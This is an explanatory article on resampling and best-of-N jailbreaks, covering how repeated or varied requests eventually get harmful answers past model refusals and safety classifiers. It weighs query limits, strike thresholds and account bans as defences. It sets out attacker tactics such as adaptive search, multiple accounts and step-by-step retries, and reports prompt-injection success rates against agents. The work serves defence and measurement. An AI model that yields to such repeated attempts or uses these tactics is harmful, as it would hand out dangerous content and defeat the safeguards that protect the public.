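# Query limits and lockouts as a defence against repeated attempts to get past AI refusals

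## Repeated attempts on refusals, and the limits meant to stop them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Their answers are partly random, so a model that refuses a request now may comply with the same request a minute later. In a resampling attack, the attacker sends a harmful request, or slight variants of it, over and over until the model complies. A company that runs a model as an online service handles every attempt, so it can cap the number of requests, lock the account for a while or close it for good. How much this helps depends on how often a single attempt succeeds, how many attempts the attacker can make before being stopped, and how many honest users the same limit would block.

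### Why a model may answer what it refused before

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, as a teaching page from the University of New Mexico explains, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then samples one. The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the next. Suppose that after some harmful request 99% of the probability lies on openings that lead to a refusal and 1% on openings that lead to a helpful reply. About one answer in a hundred will then start down the second path, and every later token builds on that start. (Real answers can also change course further on, so this is a simplification.)

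A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Low values concentrate the probability on the likeliest tokens, and high values spread it out. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, a method called greedy decoding. In principle this gives the same response every time, according to the notes for *COMS 4705*, a Columbia University course on language processing, but the programming site Real Python warns that in practice the results are still not fully deterministic. Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software reaches its Claude models, rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, according to Real Python. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out.

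In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a model's response to a harmful request changes when the request is repeated. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public test collections to four small models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each. Each model received every request 20 times, with five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. The share was 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0 and 5% to 12% at temperature 0. Larsen attributes the variation at temperature 0 to some inconsistency in the labelling model and, probably, to rounding differences in the graphics chips.

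These figures overstate how often a flat refusal turns into full compliance. Many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer, and when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with a changed outcome fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The changes were also concentrated among requests whose harm is debatable, while most of the plainly harmful requests were refused every time. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% had unstable labels (fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed), compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

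Twenty answers are too few to reveal a small risk, though. A request with a 1% chance of compliance per answer would still be refused 20 times in a row about 82% of the time, and so would look stable in an experiment of this size. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put the same requests to one model 100 times each. They suggest that safety training may amount to "probabilistic suppression", which makes harmful answers rare without ruling them out. They offer this as a hypothesis because some of the apparent successes in their data were incoherent text that an automated check had misclassified.

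### Refusals, jailbreaks and safety classifiers

On a deployed service, a refusal can come from the model itself or from a safety classifier. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes the two. When the model declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. The classifier is an automated check, separate from the model's own judgement, that looks for content against the provider's policy. It can stop a response before the first word or partway through, and the response then carries a code that identifies it as a refusal.

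Classifiers err on the side of caution, at least on the strongest models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says they run on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and also cover files, search results and whatever else the model reads. The company describes these safeguards as intentionally broad, and its *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences or machine learning can trigger them. A flag is a provider's record that a request or an answer looked harmful, and a false flag is a flag on a legitimate request.

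Nguyen and colleagues define a jailbreak as a method of obtaining a response that the model would otherwise refuse. Most jailbreaks alter the request, for example by translating it or placing it in a fictional story. Repeating a request unchanged takes no skill, which is partly why it deserves separate attention. Whatever the method, an attempt succeeds only if the model complies and no classifier stops the answer. The per-attempt success probability, p, is the chance of getting past the whole service in one try.

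### Three kinds of repeated attempt

The simplest attacker resends the same request, hoping for a different response. A second kind makes small random changes each time, ignoring earlier answers. A third, adaptive kind uses each refusal to decide what to send next. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "stochastic" attacks, which keep sampling variants of a prompt, and attacks in which a second language model runs the search and may build on the target's previous responses.

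In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an attacker repeats the same prompt 90 times, and each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. The chance that all 90 fail is 0.99^90, or about 40%, so the attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the model is no more likely to fail on the ninetieth attempt than on the first. The same calculation works for random variants of the prompt. Some wordings work better than others, but as long as the attacker draws each one afresh from the same pool, the average chance of success over the pool replaces the 1%.

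Nguyen and colleagues caution that adaptive search does not fit this pattern. The chance of success on the tenth attempt depends on what the first nine revealed, and it may be far higher than on the first. The number of attempts is then a poor measure of the danger. A good search might need only a handful, in which case a limit that comfortably stops the 90-attempt attacker would take effect too late.

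Repeating the same request can also produce attempts that are not independent, in a way that helps the provider. If the attempts are all in one conversation, each new answer depends on text that already contains the refused request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) gives this as the reason why a request blocked by a classifier is blocked again when it is resent. Anthropic's documentation says more generally that re-sending a refused request to the same model "usually results in another refusal", and recommends that developers with legitimate requests retry on a different model. A classifier may also be more consistent than the model it guards, because it does not have to sample its verdict at random.

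That is evidence against a high p but not against a small one, because a service that complied once in a hundred attempts would also "usually" refuse again.

The value of p also differs between requests, and for some it may be zero or so close to zero that no realistic number of attempts is likely to succeed. Researchers therefore tend to report the attack success rate at N attempts (ASR@N), which is the share of a set of harmful requests that got at least one harmful answer in N tries. An ASR@100 of 50% means that half of the requests got at least one harmful answer in 100 tries, not that half of the answers were harmful.

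### Limits, lockouts and bans

The outcome in the 60% example depends on the attacker's attempt budget, the number of attempts the attacker can afford or is able to make. A provider can reduce this budget in several ways.

A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given period. *Rate limits*, by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, gives three reasons for them: to prevent abuse such as flooding the service, to share access fairly and to manage the load on its machines. Limits set for those purposes are generous. OpenAI's lowest paid tier, which requires buying $5 of credit, allows 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute for its main models. All 90 attempts in the example would fit into one minute, with up to about 11,000 tokens each. Even a severe rate limit only delays an attacker who is willing to wait. At one request a minute, 90 attempts take an hour and a half.

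A cumulative limit caps total use, however slowly the requests come in. Current services have similar limits. OpenAI sets each customer a monthly usage limit in dollars ($500 on the lowest paid tier), and it advises developers to give each of their own users a daily, weekly or monthly allowance, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. These allowances renew, so a patient attacker can resume each period. A limit that never renewed would stop the attacker, but it would eventually stop every regular customer as well.

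A lockout suspends an account's access temporarily, and a ban ends it permanently. OpenAI likewise distinguishes a "temporary safety suspension" from an account closure in its help pages, and it lists attempts to bypass safeguards among the reasons for the warning that may come before either. For some models with cybersecurity uses, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity passes a set threshold. Anthropic charges for certain classifier refusals that arrive before any output, such as those concerning biology, to disrupt attempts to get round its safeguards at scale. It applies the charge only in categories where it measures few false flags.

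### What a provider can count

Any of these measures needs something to count, and the choice matters at least as much as the number at which the limit sits.

Counting all requests is easiest, because nobody has to judge what a request means. Refused requests count towards Anthropic's rate limits like any others. But a business may send thousands of harmless requests an hour, and 90 harmful ones would barely change the total. A cap low enough to stop the attacker would make the service useless to the business.

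Counting flagged requests is far more selective. Suppose a provider locks an account after five flags (the strike threshold, k) and every attempt in the example raises one. The attacker gets five attempts instead of 90, and the chance of success drops from about 60% to about 5%. Providers do keep such counts. OpenAI warns organisations whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds and cuts off their access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days. Some users have seen a notice from OpenAI that their conversations have "multiple flags" for possible cybersecurity or biological risk. Anthropic warns API customers based on thresholds of violating behaviour across their entire account.

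The main weakness of these limits is inaccurate flagging. An attempt that raises no flag doesn't count towards the threshold, while false flags move honest users closer to it, and someone who works all day on computer security or virology may collect many. Providers that want to count refusals written by the model itself also need a separate way to detect them, because they look like any other text.

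Both counts usually cover only one account. An attacker with ten accounts therefore gets ten times the attempts, unless the provider counts requests across accounts that it can tell belong to the same person or group. One account may also serve thousands of people. OpenAI's rate limits apply to organisations and projects, not to individual users, so the company asks developers to attach a stable identifier to each person who uses their product. It can then block one person without blocking the others. It also asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, which would let them get around the block.

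Websites face a similar problem with password guessing, and many lock an account after a few wrong guesses. This works only while the guesses have to go through the website. The comparison is imperfect because a wrong password is clearly wrong, while a refused request may come from someone entitled to an answer.

The 1% in the example is invented, and most of what matters in practice depends on the real numbers. How fast does success grow with the number of attempts when some requests are much harder than others, and what have experiments measured on actual models? If flags are unreliable, where should a provider set the strike threshold to balance the harm from a harmful answer against the harm of locking out an honest user? What limits do providers enforce today, and whom do those limits stop? How many accounts can one attacker run before the provider links them? How much protection remains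 once anyone can download a model and run it on their own machine, where no provider counts attempts?

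## The probability theory of repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt at a request has the same chance p of success and that no attempt affects any other. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1% and N = 90, this gives the 60% in the earlier example. When N × p is small, the result is very close to N × p, so ten attempts at 0.1% each give almost exactly 1%. As N grows, the probability rises more slowly because more of the attempts come after one has already worked.

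### What an attacker needs and what a provider can allow

Solving for N gives the number of attempts for any chosen chance of success s, where ln is the natural logarithm:

N = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p)

An attacker rounds the answer up to a whole number of attempts. A provider can use the same expression to calculate a cumulative limit on attempts, by setting s to the highest chance of success it will tolerate and rounding down. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses the expression to find how many times a model must rerun a long calculation before at least one run is likely to be right.

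If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker needs about 2,994 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider that wants to limit that chance to 5% can allow only 51 attempts.

| Chance per attempt (p) | Attempts for 95% success | Limit that holds success to 5% | Time to 95% at 50 attempts a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 298 | 5 | 6 minutes |
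| 0.1% | about 2,994 | 51 | 1 hour |
| 0.01% | about 29,956 | 512 | 10 hours |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 51,293 | 42 days |

The two numbers of attempts differ by a factor of 58 in every row, apart from rounding. If the provider underestimates p by the same factor, a limit meant to hold the chance of success to 5% allows about 95%.

The last column shows why a rate limit cannot replace a cumulative limit. A limit of fifty requests a minute still allows 72,000 a day. To hold the chance of at least one success in a year to 5% at p = 0.1%, a rate limit could allow only about one attempt a week.

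### Easy and hard requests

Real requests do not share a single p, and an average can hide the ones that matter. Imagine 100 harmful requests, of which one succeeds in 10% of attempts and the other 99 never do. The average p is 0.1%. With a limit of 51 attempts, about 1% of the requests get a harmful answer, comfortably under the 5% target. But somebody who wants the answer to that one request will get it with a probability of 99.5%. (Averaging was legitimate for the random rewordings of the previous section, because there the attacker drew a new wording each time. Here the request stays the same.)

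The spread in p across requests also changes the shape of the curve. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reported that, over a set of harmful requests, −ln(ASR@N) falls roughly as a power of N. When most requests have succeeded, that quantity is close to the share still unanswered. This was puzzling because the chance that any single request keeps failing is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power of N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found both patterns in the same data, with an exponential for each request and a power law for the average. The average falls more slowly because easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones are increasingly hard.

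Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). This means there must be enough very hard requests, in the right proportions. Meta's small Llama 3 8B, the one model in their data that did not follow a power law, fits this account. It gave a harmful answer to every request within the attempts allowed, so it had no tail of very hard requests, and the attack success rate rose faster than a power law.

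### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a forecasting method on this idea and named it SABER. They assume that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average p is α/(α + β), and a small α puts many requests very close to zero. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the distribution gives

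ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. There is a more intuitive way to read this. After j failures on a request, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j). The chance drops with every failure even though no request's own p has changed, because a request that has failed many times is probably a hard one. For an attack that makes random changes to the text, aimed at OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one of the fits gave α = 0.37 and β = 2.14. The first attempt then has a 15% chance, the attempt after ten failures about 3%, and the attempt after a hundred failures about 0.4%. A lockout therefore prevents much more if it comes early.

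For large N the formula simplifies to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C / N^α, with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

so that each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of unanswered requests by 10^α. If a test has already measured the success rate at n attempts, the number needed for a higher target τ is

N = n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

Suppose that 80% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and the target is 95%. The unanswered share has to fall from 20% to 5%, a factor of four. This takes 400 attempts in total with α = 1, about 4,200 with α = 0.37, and about 580,000 with α = 0.16. Risk therefore grows slowly when α is small. Feng and colleagues say just after this formula that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but that contradicts the formula, which their own measurements support.

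In those measurements, the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini reversed as the number of attempts grew. Based on the fitted parameters, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks, had a 27% chance of success on a single attempt, compared with 15% for random text changes. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random changes. Which attack is the greater concern therefore depends on how many attempts the provider allows.

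To test their forecasts, Feng and colleagues sampled 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They did this for twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. They then predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive method that uses each request's observed success rate as its p. The naive method does badly when successes are rare. For example, a request with p = 0.2% has an 82% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, and the naive method would then estimate p as zero. Yet 1,000 attempts at that request would have an 86% chance of producing at least one success.

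The inverse formula was also fairly accurate. Based on data from 200 attempts per request, it predicted that reaching 95% of requests would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three of the combinations. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

SABER's remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates, and underestimates are worse in a safety forecast. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an earlier method of fitting Beta distributions, which sorted success rates into bins, was biased downward. The Beta shape is also an assumption, and it passed a statistical check in nine of the twelve combinations. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that the exponent rises with N, in which case a fixed exponent would underestimate success at large N. Biroli also warns that in any finite test set, the single hardest request eventually dominates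 the remaining failures, and the curve then follows that request's exponential. A sudden steepening at large N may therefore reflect only the size of the test set, not a property of the model.

A strict limit depends mostly on the average p, not on how p is spread over requests, at least if the provider only cares about the average request. With an average p of 0.1% again, but spread over requests with α = 0.3, the expected success rate after 51 attempts is 4.6%, close to the 5% without any spread. After 2,994 attempts it is 51% instead of 95%, and reaching 95% of requests would take about 6.5 million attempts. An attacker who wants an answer to nearly every request therefore needs far more attempts than the single-p formula suggests.

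### Requests that never succeed

Under a Beta distribution every request has some chance of success, so ASR@N creeps towards 100%. Some requests may have none, for instance because a filter always catches them. Feng and colleagues allow for this by adding a share π of requests with p = 0:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − C / N^α)

If a fraction π of requests can never succeed, the success rate levels off at 1 − π as the number of attempts grows. For example, if π is 30%, no number of attempts takes the success rate above 70%.

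Measuring π is difficult because a long run of failures never proves that p is zero. As a rule of thumb, N failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of p above about 3/N. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. The small model Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 27% of the requests. For the other 73%, p may be zero, or it may be positive but below roughly 0.03%.

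For a provider with a strict limit, the distinction hardly matters. Using a sampling method explained below, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would comply with one request, about demeaning somebody over their gender, roughly five times in a trillion attempts. At 72,000 attempts a day, it would take about 23,000 years to reach a 95% chance of success. But p can be much higher for other wordings of the same request. When they had another model reword it 25 times without changing its meaning, the most successful version had an estimated p of 0.15%, so about 2,000 attempts would give the same 95% chance.

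### Attempts that depend on one another

Without independence, the exact formula is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

where each p is the chance of that attempt given that all the earlier ones failed. Dependence can push the result either way.

Reusing a wording lowers an attacker's chance of success for a given number of attempts. Suppose that 5% of the possible wordings of a request succeed 20% of the time and the rest never do, so the probability of success per attempt, p, averages 1% across wordings. A hundred attempts with a fresh wording each time have a 63% chance of at least one success. Ten wordings with ten attempts each have a 37% chance, and one wording repeated a hundred times has a 5% chance, because it must be one of the few wordings that can work. Biroli writes the general case as 1 − [average of (1 − p)^M]^N for N wordings with M answers each, where the average is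 taken over wordings. At the extreme, as *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out, any number of copies of the same response amount to one attempt.

Failed attempts that stay in the conversation can also lower the next attempt's chance of success. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this for software agents with a success rate of p₀ for a fresh start and a lower rate, p₁, when a failed attempt is in view. The chance of success within K attempts is then 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1). On a programming benchmark, the paper's rates are 76.1% for a fresh start and 11.3% after a failure, so at least one of three attempts succeeds 81% of the time, compared with 99% if the agent starts afresh each time. The effect could be much larger for refusals. If the success rate drops from 0.1% to 0.01% after the first refusal, the chance of at least one success in 2,994 attempts is 26% instead of 95%. But an attacker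 can avoid this drop by opening a new conversation, so a provider cannot rely on it.

An attacker who learns from refusals has the opposite effect. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure multiplies the next attempt's chance by 1.1. The chance of at least one success in 51 attempts, the limit that was supposed to hold it to 5%, is then about 73%. The rate of learning is invented, but the example illustrates how sensitive the limit is to the assumption of a constant p.

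Some bounds hold even when attempts are not independent. *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (2026), a mathematics paper about dividing a cake fairly, contains a general lemma that if each attempt succeeds with probability at least p, regardless of earlier outcomes, the first success takes at most 1/p attempts on average. This gives the attacker a guarantee, but the provider needs an upper limit q on each attempt's probability of success, again regardless of earlier outcomes. The probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is then at most 1 − (1 − q)^N. The upper limit is much harder to establish because it must hold for wordings that nobody has tried yet.

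### Tasks of several steps

Some harmful projects need several answers in sequence. If a task has L steps and each succeeds with probability p, one full run succeeds with probability p^L. An attacker who starts again after every refusal needs 1/p^L runs on average. One who keeps earlier answers and retries only the failed step needs an average of 1/p calls per step, or L/p in all. With five steps and p = 10%, that is 100,000 runs compared with 50 calls.

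The effect on how well a query limit works is just as large. With 51 calls, the attacker who retries single steps finishes the five-step task 59% of the time, while the attacker who always starts over finishes it about 0.04% of the time. Closing the conversation does not force the attacker to start over, because they still have the earlier answers.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) derives the same contrast for legitimate work. The expected cost grows as 1/p^m when a model must handle m steps at once, but as 1/p when it handles each step separately. Handling steps separately also adds a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the method takes several votes on each step to catch errors. An attacker must catch errors too, since retrying one step at a time works only if the attacker can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A confident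 but wrong answer at step two invalidates every step after it.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) offers some evidence on how realistic it is to assume a constant chance per step. AI agents worked through chains of 20 ordinary programming requests. If a model fails each request with the same probability h, it should complete a whole chain without a failure with probability (1 − h)^20. That prediction was too high for every model, but only by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Refusals may be less regular than programming errors. A model that has helped with step one might be more likely to help with step two, or a classifier might stop the conversation once enough of the plan is visible.

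### Forecasting rare failures across a whole service

A provider also has to consider failures that no single attacker causes. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, which produces one harmful answer a day on average. This can happen even if nobody asks twice, so a limit on each account would not prevent it.

Such failures are too rare to show up in a normal test, but its results may still be enough to estimate how fast the risk grows with the number of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. In a large volume of traffic, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which a small test will probably miss. Extreme-value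 theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, describes how the highest value in a sample grows as the sample gets larger.

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly at high scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that only one query in n should exceed. Converting that score back to a probability gives a forecast of p for the most dangerous query among n. The product formula above, with one p for each query, then gives the chance of at least one harmful answer in all the traffic.

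In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used an extreme-value method to predict, from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

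Most of these forecasts are for the probability of one specific harmful sentence. That probability takes little computation, but it leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled real answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

Estimating how often a model gives harmful answers takes many samples when those answers are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. If an answer is a thousand times likelier under the altered model, it counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling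 with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where direct sampling would usually find no harmful answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outsider cannot apply it to a closed model.

Angell and colleagues use these estimates to predict the worst case among untested queries. If F is the share of queries whose risk is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. If one query in a thousand is above the threshold, there is a 99.3% chance that 5,000 new queries will include at least one that is. They tested this method on 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, using 30% of them to predict the rest, and report a close match. But when F comes from counting the tested queries, the formula cannot predict risks greater than any found in the test. Predicting those requires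 an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues, who checked theirs only up to traffic a thousand times larger than the test.

### What the formulas take for granted

These calculations require a value of p, and small values are hard to estimate precisely. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 attempts are compatible with any p from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A provider that wants to keep the chance of a successful attack at or below 5% would have to choose a limit somewhere between 28 and 106 attempts.

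The measured p also depends on the judge that decides which answers count as harmful. The judge is usually another language model, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that its mistakes accumulate over attempts just as real successes do. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in a thousand will find a false success for 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts each. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that counting an attack as successful after one harmful verdict, instead of requiring ten in a row, raised success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. In a human audit of answers from one of the models that Biroli studied, only 14% of those that the main automated judge had flagged were harmful. But about 3% of the answers that neither of Biroli's automated judges had flagged were harmful, so a judge's mistakes can also make p look too low.

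The forecasts assume that future requests resemble the tested ones. Feng and colleagues note that α and β describe one set of requests under one attack, and may change if either does. Jones and colleagues leave out attackers who adjust their queries to the model's responses. The value of p can also change over time, since a provider can retrain the model or tighten a classifier between attempts. Slow rate limits are therefore somewhat more useful if the provider fixes weaknesses in the meantime, but an update can also introduce new ones.

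Finally, the formulas count successes but don't measure how harmful each one is. A limit that cuts the success rate from 95% to 5% need not cut harm in the same proportion, because the requests that still succeed are the easy ones. Larsen's results suggest that these may also be the milder ones. If that pattern holds more widely, a strict limit would reduce harm by a larger proportion than it reduces the success rate, but whether it holds depends on the model and can't be derived from the formulas.

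## Experiments that count attempts until a refusal fails

The best-known measurement of repeated attempts is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which appeared in December 2024 and again at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. A program makes small random changes to a harmful request and sends each version to the model until it gets a harmful answer or runs out of attempts. The changes don't depend on the model's earlier replies. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89% of requests and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. The method also worked on o1, an early reasoning model, and on models with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The success rate kept rising with more attempts, following the power-law-like curve described earlier. At 50 attempts a minute, 10,000 attempts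 take three hours and twenty minutes.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and none of the studies below repeats the 10,000-attempt test on a 2026 model. In the closest test, He and colleagues ran the same attack with only 20 attempts per request. It succeeded on 12% of 100 requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% against GPT-5 and 2% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also ran it on GPT-4o, where it succeeded on 54.5% of requests, but that test allowed 100 attempts per request and used different requests and a different judge. The newer models may well be more resistant, but these figures can't show by how much.

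### Results for 2026 models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) covers far more requests, with fewer attempts at each. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, put 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed. The most successful attack was an adaptive search, in which another language model rewrote the prompt over up to three rounds and tried several versions. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1.

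A single persuasive rewording succeeded on 3.0%, 0.4% and 7.6% of requests respectively. On Fable 5.1, then, the whole search did barely better than one prompt, and no query limit can stop an attack that works the first time. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1 than for the other two, which may explain part of the difference in results. Fixed disguises, which do not adapt to the model, nearly always failed. Six of them, applied to every request, produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5 in 46,956 attempts on each model.

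In the adaptive search, a little over half of the successes against the two Fable models came in the first round. Franco concludes that further rounds help an attacker little. That is true of the three rounds tested, but extending it to thousands of attempts would be risky. The curve for GPT-4.1-mini in the previous section also rose fastest at the start, yet still reached 93% of requests by the thousandth attempt.

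Anthropic has published success rates by number of attempts for a related attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. VentureBeat reported the figures from the document released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

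If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would have given a 98% chance of at least one success. The measured rate rose more slowly, which suggests that some test cases were much harder than others, just as some harmful requests are. But these figures are a poor guide to account limits, because the attacker in a prompt injection doesn't need an account. The victim's own agent reads the hidden text, so any strike would count against the victim's account.

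### One hundred answers to an unchanged request

Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition by itself, with no changes to the text. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and collected 100 answers to each, leaving the temperature at the default of the software that ran the model. With a single answer per request, none of the 50 had succeeded by any of their three automated measures. With 100 answers, the result depended heavily on the measure:

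| How they judged success | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching (no stock refusal phrase in the answer) | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A language model that also checks for specific, convincing content | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

Keyword matching fails here because a model that answers 100 times will sometimes produce nonsense, which contains no refusal phrase and so isn't counted as a refusal. The rates in the last two rows are more credible and still well above zero. *Depth, Not Breadth*, from July 2026, reports a similar test on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, in which 52 of 100 requests, repeated unchanged, got at least one harmful answer in 100 tries. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the results show that plain repetition can work, but not that it works on today's services.

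### How repetition multiplies a judge's errors

A judge's mistakes accumulate over attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks. With 50 answers per request and independent errors, it would record at least one false success for 39.5% of requests even if the model never wrote anything harmful.

Missing a harmful answer is the opposite mistake, and it does not build up in the same way. A judge that misses half of all harmful answers will usually still flag at least one when a request has produced several. The two kinds of error therefore don't cancel out, and the measured success rate tends to overstate the true rate by more as the number of answers grows.

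Even a very small error rate in judging answers can change the number of requests counted as successes. In the Llama 2 experiment, the language-model judge counted 25 requests as successes and the manual review counted 21. If the manual review was right, the judge wrongly counted 4 of the other 29 requests as successes. A judge that wrongly accepted only about one answer in 700 would make that many errors.

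*Depth, Not Breadth* used two judges to score the same stored answers. One checked whether the answer completed the harmful task. The other was a safety classifier, which also reacts to harmful intent that an answer merely repeats. In a test on Google's Gemma 2 9B, the first judge rated 1.9% of answers harmful and the classifier 18.2%. Over 100 tries per request, attacks succeeded on 41% of requests according to the first judge and 99% according to the classifier.

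The results from Franco's panel of judges suggest the same thing. A quick automated scorer picked out apparent successes during each attack, and the panel then reviewed them. Against Opus 4.8, the panel upheld about 55% of the apparent successes from both the tree search and the single rewording, but only 15.5% of those from a third attack, which could send up to 96 prompts per request. This difference would be expected if the scorer's errors accumulated over repeated prompts, although the tree search also sent several prompts per request and its rate was no lower than the single rewording's.

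A genuine success can also give the attacker almost nothing useful. *Depth, Not Breadth* graded the successes from one of its attacks by how much usable detail they contained. On Llama 3.1 8B, 67 of 100 requests had at least one answer that the judge accepted, but only 24 had one with operationally useful details. The corresponding counts were 22 and 8 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, and 15 and 1 on Gemma.

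### Comparing attacks at equal numbers of calls

Reported success rates often come from attacks that had very different numbers of tries. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues on the open model Vicuna 7B, an attack with up to 25 tries per request beat an attack with one try, by 64% to 32%. When both had at most five tries, it lost by 16% to 66%. (The change also left the losing attack with fewer starting points, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.)

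He and colleagues therefore compared 11 attacks at equal numbers of calls to the target model. Every reply counts as a call, including refusals and blocked answers. They chose this unit because every attack on a closed model has to make such calls, anyone can count them, and providers restrict them through rate limits, abuse detection and suspensions. They counted calls to the attacker's own helper model separately. Those calls use the attacker's computing time, but the target model's provider never sees them.

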